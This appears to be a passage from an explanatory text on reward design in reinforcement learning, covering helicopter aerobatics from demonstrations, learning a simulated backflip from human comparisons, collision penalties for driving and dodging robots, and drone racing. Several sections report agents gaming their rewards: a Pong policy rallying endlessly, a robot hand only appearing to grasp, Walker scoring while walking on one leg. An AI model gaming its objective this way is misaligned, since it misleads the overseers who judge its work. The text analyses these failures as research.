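The reward function in step 4 has the same form as the 2006 one, but its weights mattered much less. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the helicopter could very nearly fly the target and seldom had to trade one error against another. This kind of target also measures progress, so a helicopter that hovers instead of looping scores badly. It leaves little room for reward hacking, since the only way to score well throughout is to fly the path.

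### What the helicopter flew

The tic-toc worked on the first attempt. In the rolls, the spread (standard deviation) of the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 metres with the hand-written path to about 2.3 metres, and the helicopter used less thrust. Coates and colleagues also had it fly a complete airshow, with loops, stall turns, flips, rolls, a tic-toc and a fast backward funnel called a hurricane in quick succession. The root-mean-square position error fell from 3.29 metres on the first flight to 1.75 metres after they added data from the helicopter's own flights to the simulator. By 2010 the team could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

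The researchers reported that the helicopter flew as well as their pilot and often better. The inferred loops were rounder than those Oku had flown, although nobody had specified that loops should be round, and the helicopter followed its path more consistently than he did. Consistency is a fair measure for an airshow, but it measures how well the controller follows the inferred path, not whether that path is a good tic-toc. To judge the quality of the flying, the researchers relied partly on Oku, who agreed that the helicopter had flown better than he had in his demonstrations. He was well placed to judge, but he was one person, and he was comparing the helicopter with his own flights.

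Abbeel and colleagues later used demonstrations of ordinary flips to teach the helicopter a stunt called chaos, in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. They redesigned the controller to track the tilt of the rotor regardless of which way the nose pointed, and then set the spin to 320 degrees a second. Nobody had to demonstrate chaos, but the engineers had to understand the stunt well enough to separate the flips from the spin.

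The other result was autorotation, a landing without engine power. Air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to land softly. The helicopter did this 25 times without damage. For the final slowing-down before touchdown, the researchers took Oku's best demonstration and slowed it further, because the safest way to land was different for him and the helicopter. Oku could judge height above the ground better than the helicopter's sensors could, so he preferred to come in fast and time his last movement precisely. The helicopter could measure its rotor speed more accurately than he could and did not need the extra forward speed.

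### What a demonstration requires

The Stanford group avoided most of the work they had failed at with the tic-toc by using several recordings of a pilot instead of a formula. They did not have to list the ways a tic-toc can go wrong or find weights that would prevent them. Demonstrations therefore already offer part of what people hope to get from preference comparisons.

Copying a pilot requires a person who can perform the manoeuvre and a machine that a person can control. A helicopter has four controls, which fit on two sticks, and hobbyists have spent decades learning to use them. A robot with a dozen joints has no pilot to record, and neither did the simulated robot that learned a backflip from comparisons. The pilot's errors must also vary between flights. If he loses height at the same point every time, the program cannot distinguish that error from what he intended. The advice about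 staying in place guarded against this kind of error, but the researchers could give it only because they already knew what a good flip looks like.

### Showing against judging

People who favour comparisons answer that judging takes less skill than performing. Someone can learn to judge a power loop without the years it takes to learn to fly one. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, says that inverse reinforcement learning often struggles in robotics because good demonstrations are hard to get. But an untrained judge may miss a fault that an expert would notice, and Oku was a useful judge of the airshow because he could fly one himself.

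Demonstrations have an advantage over comparisons because each one carries far more information. If each of the 24 weights in the 2006 reward could take only four values, there would be 4²⁴ = 2⁴⁸ possible reward functions. Even a perfect judge with perfectly chosen clips cannot be sure of ruling out more than half of the remaining candidates with each answer, so finding the right one could take 48 comparisons. A reward model has many more than 24 adjustable numbers, and real judges make mistakes. A five-second demonstration, recorded 100 times a second with twelve numbers for the helicopter's state and four for its controls, contains 8,000 numbers. They are far from independent, but together they distinguish one way of flying from almost all others. Palan also calls comparisons very inefficient, because they are used to learn a complicated function from yes-or-no answers.

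However, we cannot tell from the 8,000 numbers which of them mattered to the pilot. If a recorded flip drifts three metres to the left, nothing in the recording marks the drift as a mistake. A judge who sees that flip next to one that stays in place can settle whether it was a mistake with a single answer. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that demonstrations give a broad but noisy picture of what the person wants, and comparisons resolve particular points that the demonstrations leave open. It therefore recommends starting with demonstrations and moving on to comparisons, and offers a proof that this order is the most efficient.

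Experiments support using both demonstrations and comparisons. In numerical tests, Palan found that DemPref, which combines them, learned significantly more efficiently than comparisons alone. In a user study, people rated the robot trained with DemPref as better at learning what they wanted than one trained by inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports simulated tests, each repeated 100 times with a different true reward function. In one set of runs, the learned reward was significantly further from the true one, especially after only a few comparisons, which the paper attributes to how much information a demonstration had carried.

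Researchers usually combine demonstrations and comparisons by training on the demonstrations first, then adjusting the reward model with comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) reports that this works well in practice, but that the second stage may erase information found only in the demonstrations. Some researchers avoid the two stages by ranking the demonstrations and turning the ranking into comparisons. This gives good results but discards some of the valuable information in the demonstrations. For example, a comparison between two of Oku's tic-tocs shows which was better, but not that both were better than nearly anything else a helicopter might do.

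## A simulated backflip learned from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues set out to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They wanted to show that comparisons could teach a stunt that had no demonstration to copy and no obvious formula. Members of the team also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand, which OpenAI published.

### A formula that took two hours to write

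Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for the standard version of the robot, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. At each step the policy receives eleven numbers about the robot's posture and motion, and sets a torque (a turning force) between −1 and 1 at each of the three joints. The backflip formula, which took two hours to write, is

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

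In the code, each name stands for entries in the list of eleven numbers or in the list of torques. The documentation gives their meanings:

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| backroll | how fast the torso turns backwards, in radians a second |
| height | height of the top of the robot, in metres (1.25 at the start) |
| vel_act | torque times turning speed, added up over the three joints |
| backslide | how fast the robot moves backwards, in metres a second |

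Torque times turning speed is mechanical power, so the term vel_act is positive when the joints push in the direction they are moving and negative when they brake.

Backroll has the largest effect on the reward because it multiplies everything else. A simulated step lasts 0.008 seconds, so adding up the turning speeds of all the steps and multiplying by 0.008 gives the angle through which the torso has turned. One full backward turn is 2π, or about 6.28 radians, and adds 6.28 / 0.008 ≈ 785 to the sum of backroll. If the height of the robot's top averages about 1.25 metres, the height term raises this to roughly 1,080 points. Turning forwards by the same angle at the same height subtracts the same number of points, so rocking to and fro earns almost nothing.

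Hopper earns points for every backflip because flipping is its task, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle was rewarded for every lap by mistake.

No term rewards landing, pausing, finishing upright or moving smoothly. Coming down on the foot helps only because the robot needs its foot to push off for the next flip, and it could end the last flip of an episode on its head without penalty. The weights also have odd side effects. If all three joints brake at full torque while turning at 5 radians a second, vel_act is −15, the bracket falls below zero, and the robot briefly earns points by rotating forwards. That probably does little harm, because a joint cannot brake for long, but few people would notice it from reading the formula.

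Adding a rule about landing can create new faults. *Text2Reward* (2023), which uses a language model to write reward code, includes a backflip reward for Hopper with a penalty of 100 points meant to apply when anything but the foot touches the ground. Instead of measuring contact, the code applies the penalty whenever the top of the robot is below 1.25 metres or either of two joint angles is negative, so a robot that crouches before a jump would lose 100 points at every step. The code rewards flipping by the turning speed of the foot joint in either direction, so a robot could earn that reward by waggling its foot.

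By default, the standard task ends an episode as soon as the torso leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or the top of the robot drops below 0.7 metres, which makes a backflip impossible. With this rule switched off, every episode runs for 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from all their robot tasks because a program can learn what the designer wants from when an episode stops. They replaced them with a penalty in the task's own reward, and the program had to learn about the penalty like everything else.

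### Three processes running at once

Their method trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, with three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy practises in the simulator, and a standard learning algorithm changes it to raise the sum of the rewards that the current reward model gives.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice and shows them to a judge, who can choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell".
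3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers collected so far.

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons each. It scored each moment using only the robot's observations and commands at that moment.

The reward model keeps changing while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. They added a small bonus for variety in the commands so that the policy would keep exploring as the rewards shifted. OpenAI released the whole system, including a web page for the judges, in under 1,000 lines of code, not counting the learning algorithms.

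### From summed rewards to a probability

A judge gives an answer such as "left", but the policy needs a number for every moment. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the learned rewards over two clips. The model assumes that the judge prefers clip 1 with probability

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

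Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose the reward model gives a clip of half a backflip a total reward of 3 and a clip of aimless hopping a total reward of 1. Then the probability that the judge prefers the half backflip is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)) = 20.09 / 22.80, or about 0.88.

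Training adjusts the reward model to make the judge's actual answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred) ]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the judge chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and a tie makes both of them ½. The program discards comparisons that the judge could not make. In the example, the loss is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13 if the judge prefers the half flip, as the model expected, and −log 0.12 ≈ 2.13 if the judge prefers the hopping. A surprising answer therefore changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

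Each label records a preference between two whole clips, without identifying the moment that decided it. Each adjustment raises the total reward for the preferred clip and lowers the total for the other, so moments that often appear in preferred clips end up with high rewards. A preferred clip that stops halfway through a flip can still raise the reward for taking off.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every moment changes none of the probabilities, as in the bicycle example, where comparisons could not distinguish +1 and −1 from +2 and 0. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards so that their average is zero. Every episode in their experiments had the same length, so a constant would have added the same amount to every policy's total and could not have changed which policy was best. A constant can change the best policy for a bicycle whose ride ends when it reaches the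 goal, because some policies then collect the constant for longer than others.

### Allowing for mistakes and choosing the questions

People sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a judge who prefers a clip that is 10 points worse has done something with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the loss for that one answer is 10. The reward model would then change a great deal to accommodate a slip. To prevent this, the program assumes that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time:

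P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

The half flip's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.84. The better clip's probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap between the two clips, so no single answer can add more than −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss.

The program trains three reward models and averages them. Each learns from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so the models agree where labels are plentiful and tend to differ where they are scarce. The program uses this disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the probability that the judge will prefer the first clip, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair, the judge sees it. If all three give 0.5, the clips are probably equally good, and the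 program skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation because it ignores how much an answer would improve the behaviour, and they found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The judge makes a quarter of the comparisons before training begins, using behaviour from a randomly initialised policy. The judge makes the rest during training, at a rate that gradually falls and reaches half its initial value after two million timesteps.

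### Tests on tasks with a known score

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running forwards or balancing a pole, that already had reward functions. They hid the reward from the learning program and used it to grade the result. Some labels came from people and others from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The program's labels, called synthetic preferences, are useful for experiments because they require no human labour and are always consistent.

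With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. Marklund and colleagues warn about this effect, but it apparently helped here.

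Human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones. This estimate is rough because each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five. An author labelled two of the tasks because time was short. On Hopper's ordinary running task, one contractor departed from the labelling schedule, which made progress irregular.

The Ant, a four-legged robot, was the exception. Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones, apparently because the judges were told to prefer an Ant that was standing upright. The hand-written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The designers had therefore foreseen that the Ant might fall over, and had addressed this in both the reward and the instructions. With human judges, they didn't have to choose how much weight to give standing upright relative to speed. The judges were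 to prefer an upright Ant to a faster one that wasn't upright, and to compare speed only when both robots were upright or neither was.

The other instructions were equally specific. For running, Hopper's judges had to look first at how far its middle moved to the right and use its height to break ties. For a robot arm that has to reach a dot, judges had to rate being close for a while and then far away as worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. Because these instructions are reward functions put into words, the experiments show that a program can recover a known goal from several hundred comparisons, but they do not test whether a judge can convey a goal that nobody has written down. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques from these tasks, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

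### Why the judge has to keep watching

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic labels for each test. Replacing the clips with single frames made the results much worse. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. Very short clips wasted the judges' time, because people took a while to work out what they were looking at. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which this delay stopped mattering. Fitting the reward model to exact scores instead of comparisons also gave worse results on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the scores varied so much.

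When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gaps. In the video game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once the labels stop, the policy goes on to reach situations that no judge has seen. The reward model's estimates for those situations are guesses, and if they are too high, the policy seeks those situations out.

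Before it learns to flip, the Hopper twitches and falls over. A judge can prefer the clip in which it happens to tip backwards, but no clip shows a landing, so the labels contain no information about how to land. Judges can compare landings only once the policy has learned to rotate the body far enough, and new labels can then correct a bad landing. The method therefore depends on collecting new labels as the policy improves, and on judges noticing failures. In the same project, judges failed to notice that a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

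### Nine hundred answers and two animations

The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which the judge made in less than an hour, at under four seconds each. Meanwhile, Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of footage, so the judge saw about 1 percent of the practice. Leike and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1 percent for the method in general. Christiano and colleagues report that Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat. With similar numbers of comparisons, they taught a two-legged running robot to move forward on one leg and a car in a racing game to stay level with the traffic.

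The authors, who had designed the algorithm and knew what kind of answer would help it, judged these clips themselves. Leike and colleagues mention backflips when describing what half an hour of feedback from a non-expert can achieve, but the non-experts in the project worked on the tasks with known scores.

OpenAI writes that the hand-written reward also succeeded but that the result was "a lot less elegant". The evidence is two short animations shown side by side. Nobody scored the flips, counted failed landings or asked outsiders which version they preferred. Viewers may well agree with OpenAI, and elegance is hard to measure. But the people who judged the flips had also trained the one they preferred, according to their own taste, and they compared it with a formula on which they had spent two hours. A specialist might have closed the gap by adding terms for landing and smoothness.

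The times are also hard to compare, because setting two hours against one leaves out the work of building the system that collects the labels and learns from them, which designers do only once.

### Scoring the same stunt

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) compared handcrafted and learned rewards quantitatively in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*. They trained one policy on the handcrafted backflip reward and another on comparisons made by a judge who wanted as many backflips as possible in eight seconds. Their own method used a video of the best episode from the policy trained on the handcrafted reward. A person saw 0.3-second clips of Hopper beside the matching part of the video and rated their similarity from 1 to 5, and a network trained on these ratings supplied the reward.

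| Source of the reward | Human answers | Highest score on the handcrafted reward | Backflips in eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted formula | none | 19,859.81 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 |
| Ratings against the video | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 |

Learning from comparisons gave the worst results in both columns, but it used 350 labels, while OpenAI's backflip used about 900. The scores also favor the handcrafted policy because they come from the formula it was trained on, and Gandhi and colleagues say they were not surprised that it scored highest. Learning from ratings had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the ratings rewarded Hopper for resembling that policy. Gandhi and colleagues also counted flips by hand, which is a fairer measure but a coarse one.

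Both policies made two flips, but the one trained on the ratings scored 3,365 and the handcrafted one scored almost 20,000. If the formula and time step were the published ones, two full turns at ordinary height earn roughly 2,200 points. That is not far from the first score, but around nine tenths of the handcrafted policy's points must have come from something else, either the term for joint power or turning that did not count as a flip. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the handcrafted policy was about six times better at backflips. The formula mostly rewarded something other than what its designers wanted, though this may not be reward hacking, since the robot did flip.

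### Fifty comparisons instead of 900

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons. They changed two things about how the robot practises.

Before the judge compares any clips, the robot explores for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is larger the farther a new state is from its near neighbours among the states already visited. The judge's first clips then show varied movements instead of random twitching, which is hard to compare and teaches the reward model little.

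The other change was to reuse old experience. TRPO learns only from what the current policy has just done, because older experience came from a different policy. Lee and colleagues used an algorithm that stores all its experience and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so the program recalculates them after every round of labels. In tests on a four-legged walking task, recalculating improved the results significantly, and exploring first improved them further.

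Fifty yes-or-no answers hold at most 50 bits of information, but that can be enough for a basic backflip because the reward can be simple. OpenAI's formula mostly rewards turning backwards, and the physics and the learning algorithm determine the rest of the movement. Other behaviours took more comparisons. Lee and colleagues used 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg, and on the standard running and walking tasks their method needed 1,400 synthetic labels to match training on the true reward.

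The eighteenfold drop in comparisons over four years does not show that learning a backflip became eighteen times more efficient, because the two experiments differed in other ways. The later clips were one second long instead of 1.5, and the judges, who were the authors in both cases, were different people. Neither team scored its flips, so the quality may differ too.

*PEBBLE* also describes an unforeseen failure, in which a simulated two-legged robot called Walker earned the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while walking on only one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 comparisons to train it to walk on both, without having to add a term for using both legs or find a weight for that term. The fault was easy to catch because anybody can see in a second that a robot is dragging a leg.

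### Two turns in one jump

A reward without memory, called a Markovian reward, suits a single backflip because every moment spent turning backwards in the air is good, but it doesn't suit a double backflip. If the judge wants exactly two turns in each jump, what Hopper should do when it is upside down, one metre up and turning backwards depends on which turn it is making. It should stay tucked and go round again if this is the first turn, but get ready to land if it is the second. As with the drone's loop, a Markovian reward can score the two moments differently only if the state records how many turns the robot has made since take-off.

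Hopper's state partly records how many turns the robot has made. Gymnasium lists no upper or lower limit for the torso's angle, so the angle can keep growing from one turn to the next. This gives the number of turns since the start of the episode, not since the last jump. A reward model could in theory learn that every second turn should end in a landing, but one botched jump would make the count unreliable.

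Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave the reward model a memory. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which can relate each moment in a sequence to earlier ones. Their version of the Bradley–Terry formula replaces the plain sum of rewards over a clip with a weighted one:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

The reward r_t at step t depends on everything in the clip up to that step. The weight w_t depends on the whole clip and represents how much that moment influenced the judge. If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the present moment, the formula reduces to the one Christiano and colleagues used. The weights help fit the labels, but the policy trains only on the rewards, which the transformer computes from the most recent 100 steps. For Hopper, that is 0.8 seconds at the usual step length, perhaps enough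 to cover a jump.

With this reward model, Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons, in three rounds of 100. Training followed *PEBBLE*, with exploration first and recalculated rewards. A policy trained with a Markovian reward model failed to learn the backflip, but Kim and colleagues report this in one sentence, without a score or a number of attempts. The failure does not prove that the reward model needs memory. A reward for jumping high and spinning fast has no memory either, and with the right weights its best policy might turn twice per jump. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports another double backflip, learned from 1,032 preferences. The judge compared whole groups of clips, so one decision produced several preferences, and finished in 34 minutes.

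Better evidence for memory comes from tasks scored from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for expert behaviour. Kim and colleagues labelled recordings of Hopper hopping forwards and trained policies on them. On one set of recordings, the policy with a Markovian reward model averaged about 12, though its results varied greatly between runs. The policy with the transformer averaged about 85, as good as training on the true reward. On the corresponding recordings of Walker, memory made no difference, with averages of 72 and 71.

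Memory can matter even when the task does not require it, because people judge a clip as a whole. The instructions for Hopper were to mark down an unsteady landing even if the robot had travelled further, and people need to see several moments to tell whether a landing is unsteady. Synthetic preferences avoid this complication because they are calculated by adding up a Markovian reward. When Kim and colleagues replaced the human labels with synthetic ones, the Markovian model's average on the same Hopper recordings rose from 12 to 63. On another set of Hopper recordings with synthetic labels, it scored 80 to the transformer's 39. Human and synthetic preferences often differed on the same clips, and Kim and colleagues warn that tests with synthetic preferences alone can be misleading.

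## Avoiding obstacles at speed: how large should a collision penalty be?

A car or drone that moves fast among obstacles can wreck itself or hurt someone, while a simulated robot that lands a backflip badly just loses a few points and tries again. The designer of the car or drone therefore has to decide how many points to deduct for a collision compared with a late arrival. If the penalty is too small, the highest-scoring policy hits things to save time. If it is too large, a policy that is still learning scores best by not moving at all.

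### The price of a shortcut

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy reward for a car that must drive round obstacles to a goal. The car gets −1 for each step it spends within 0.1 units of an obstacle, 10 when it comes within 0.5 units of the goal, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the paper's experiments, the 10 points for the goal are worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.18 if the car arrives after 20 steps and 10 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 6.69 after 40.

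Suppose two routes reach the goal, where the run ends. The direct route takes 20 steps and touches an obstacle during one of them, and the detour takes 40 steps and touches nothing. If the contact does not stop the car, the penalty is at most 1 point. The direct route then earns at least 7.18 points and the detour earns 6.69, so the policy that maximizes reward hits the obstacle. The car is also penalized for each step it spends near an obstacle, so it can reduce the total penalty by driving past faster, whereas a careful driver would slow down.

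A slightly larger penalty fixes this. The detour earns more than the direct route once the penalty exceeds 1.49 if the car hits the obstacle at the start of the direct route, or 1.82 if it does so at the end, so a penalty of 2 is enough. A much larger penalty also works for a car that can drive the detour without a collision, because that car earns 6.69 whatever the penalty is, and standing still earns 0.

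A car that is still learning cannot drive the detour cleanly. Suppose now that a crash ends the run, and that when one happens it happens halfway along the route. If the car crashes on the detour with probability q and the penalty is P, the detour earns on average

(1 − q) × 6.69 − q × 0.82 × P

where 0.82 is the discount after 20 steps. When this falls below 0, the car does better to stay parked. A similar sum gives the crash risk at which the shortcut stops being worth taking.

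| Penalty for a crash | The shortcut beats a clean detour if its crash risk is below | Parking beats the detour if the detour's crash risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 45% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.8% |

The collision penalty determines both how much risk a trained car will take and whether a beginner keeps trying, which makes it an example of what Booth and colleagues call an overloaded reward. With a penalty of 2, a learner that crashes on three detours out of four still gets more reward by driving than by staying parked, but a trained car will accept a one-in-seven risk of a crash to save 20 steps. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that risk to about one in 600, but a learner that crashes on one detour in a hundred then gets more reward by staying parked, and so never practices driving.

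### The crash rate at which driving beats parking

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this trade-off into a test that anyone can apply to a reward function without training a policy. They compare three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway there, and in the last it stays parked. Let G be the sum of the rewards over a drive. They then solve

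G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

for p, the share of successful trips at which driving and parking score the same. Any policy that succeeds more often than this outscores a parked car.

In their worked example, a crash scores −10, parking scores −5 and a success scores 10. The equation gives p = 0.25, so a car that crashes three times for every successful trip scores the same on average as one that stays parked. If each trip is a kilometre long, the car covers 0.83 kilometres per crash: a third of a kilometre on successful trips and half a kilometre on the trip that fails. For the toy reward above, if a crash deducts 1 point and ends the trip, p = 1/11, or ten crashes for every success.

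Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. Nine of the ten gave enough detail for the test. In seven of those nine, the drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked, so driving scores higher however often the car crashes. The other two reward functions rank the drives correctly but still reward very dangerous driving. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher than staying parked.

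The formulas Knox and colleagues collected show how this happens. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) deducted 10 points for a collision, but their car earned almost 5 points every tenth of a second at its best speed, so it made up for a crash in about a fifth of a second of driving. Min, Kim and Huh (2019) also deducted 10 points and gave 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle, so overtaking twenty vehicles made up for a crash. In the original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earned 1 point per metre of progress, and even the greatest possible collision damage subtracted only 0.00002 points. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route would therefore score roughly 500 points more than a parked car.

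A collision penalty is large or small only in relation to what the car gains by driving. The strictest formula, which Cai, Luo and colleagues (2019) wrote for driving through crowds, has a penalty that looks severe. It deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres a second, which is 1,500 points at a walking pace of 1 metre a second. It also deducts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second that passes. Suppose a trip takes one minute, and a parked car waits two minutes until time runs out. Driving then saves 60 points on each successful trip, so the savings from about 24 successful trips outweigh one crash. To reject every policy that crashes more than once in 100,000 trips, a designer who gives 10 points for arrival would have to deduct about a million points for a crash.

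These results do not show that anyone planned to deploy such cars on public roads. The cars were simulated, and Knox and colleagues exempt one of the nine tasks from real-world standards because it was a racing video game. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training. If a car earns reward for progress, discounting would usually make the collision penalty even weaker relative to that reward, because the penalty comes at the end of the drive and is discounted more.

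A car trained with a large collision penalty may never leave the kerb, which is the obvious argument for a small one. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the algorithm would then have correctly learned that its current policy is not safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, the small penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the true reward determines which policy is best by the end of training.

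Few designers seem to have worked this way. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This process favours whichever penalty lets an untrained agent learn, but doesn't check how much risk that penalty permits. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers self-driving cars, still found that researchers pay too little attention to reward design and that conflicts between aims are hard to resolve.

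### A robot that jumped backwards every time

Standing still doesn't protect a robot from a ball flying at it. *REBot* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with twelve joints, to dodge objects that reach it in less than 1.5 seconds. In that time, the robot usually cannot gain enough speed to follow a newly planned path, so it has to jump or crouch. The robot stands still until an object approaches, then switches to an avoidance policy. If the dodge leaves it tilted, too low or moving its joints too fast, it switches to a recovery policy that steadies it.

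The reward function for the avoidance policy has eight main terms:

| Term | What the robot receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Distance | −exp(−gap), where the gap is the distance to the surface of the obstacle |
| Collision | +1 without contact, −1 with contact |
| Walk | up to 1 when diagonally opposite feet touch the ground together |
| Energy | minus the mechanical power of the joints |
| Contact | minus the squared change in the vertical force on each foot |
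| Diversity | a bonus for commands that vary from one situation to another |
| Threat | minus the difference from a target speed that rises as time runs short |
| Direction | positive for moving away from the obstacle, negative for moving towards it |

Xu and colleagues group the first two terms as the avoidance reward, the next three as regularisation, and the last three as the adaptive reward. The regularisation terms keep the movements stable and natural. Ten further terms discourage behaviour such as stumbling and abrupt commands.

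The distance term penalises the robot before anything touches it. The term is −1 at a gap of zero, −0.37 at one metre and −0.14 at two metres, so a near miss scores worse than a wide one. Xu and colleagues write the reward as a plain sum, but joint power exceeds 500 watts in the hardest dodges, while the collision term changes by only 2 points on contact. Unless the designer scales the energy term down, standing still and being hit would score better than jumping. The scale therefore determines how much effort avoiding a collision is worth, just as the car's collision penalty determines how much delay it is worth.

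The adaptive terms were added because, without them, training settled on one evasive movement, such as jumping backwards, and the robot repeated it wherever the obstacle came from. Jumping backwards works well against a ball from the front, and the Go2's legs make it easier than jumping forwards, but it works poorly against a ball from behind. The collision term already penalised being hit, so the reward probably described the task correctly and the learner had got stuck on a partial solution. But the diversity bonus is not potential-based, so it may change which policy is best. The direction term has a similar weakness, because it gives no reward for a sidestep at right angles to the line between the robot and the obstacle, even if that is the quickest way to avoid a collision.

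In simulation, the robot avoided 5 percent of obstacles when it had less than 0.5 seconds to react, 65 percent when it had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and 81 percent when it had 1.5 to 4 seconds. Two earlier methods avoided 11 and 9 percent when they had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The comparison favors the new method because one of the earlier methods was designed for stationary obstacles and the other, by Fan, Lu and colleagues (2025), for drones.

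When Xu and colleagues removed the adaptive terms, success in the middle range fell from 65 to 59 percent. Their index of gait diversity fell by about 40 percent, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the index measures how much the policy's commands vary in the same situation. A robot that always jumps backwards with some random variation could score well on it. Training normally began with stationary obstacles that appeared suddenly and moved on to flying ones. Skipping the stationary obstacles had a larger effect than removing the adaptive terms. Success in the middle range fell to 48 percent according to their results table, although they describe a decline of only 5 percent in the text.

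The success rate on the real Go2 was 56 percent, with a motion-capture system tracking the robot and the balls, sticks and feet aimed at it. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to motors, delays and friction that the simulator did not reproduce, and a better reward function would not have corrected those mismatches.

### A short formula that beat champion pilots

Drone racing is a case in which a short hand-written reward was enough. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built a system called Swift that raced against three human champions on a real track. The track had seven square gates and a lap of 75 metres, and a race was three laps. Swift's reward function has four terms:

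reward = progress + camera view + smooth commands − crash

Progress is how much closer the drone has moved to the centre of the next gate since the previous step. The camera term is larger when the camera points at that gate, because seeing the gate helps the drone work out where it is. The command term discourages fast turning and sudden changes. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the training episode.

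Training the policy for 100 million simulated steps took 50 minutes on one workstation. Most of the ingenuity went into the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone for about 50 seconds on the real track and measured how its sensors and motion differed from the simulation. They then added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. They also tested other methods in simulation with realistic errors, including an earlier policy trained by reinforcement learning on idealised flight. None completed a lap until it had access to the same data.

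Swift won 15 of its 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and flew the fastest race by half a second. It had some advantages apart from its reward function. It could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot, and it reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images a second as Swift's.

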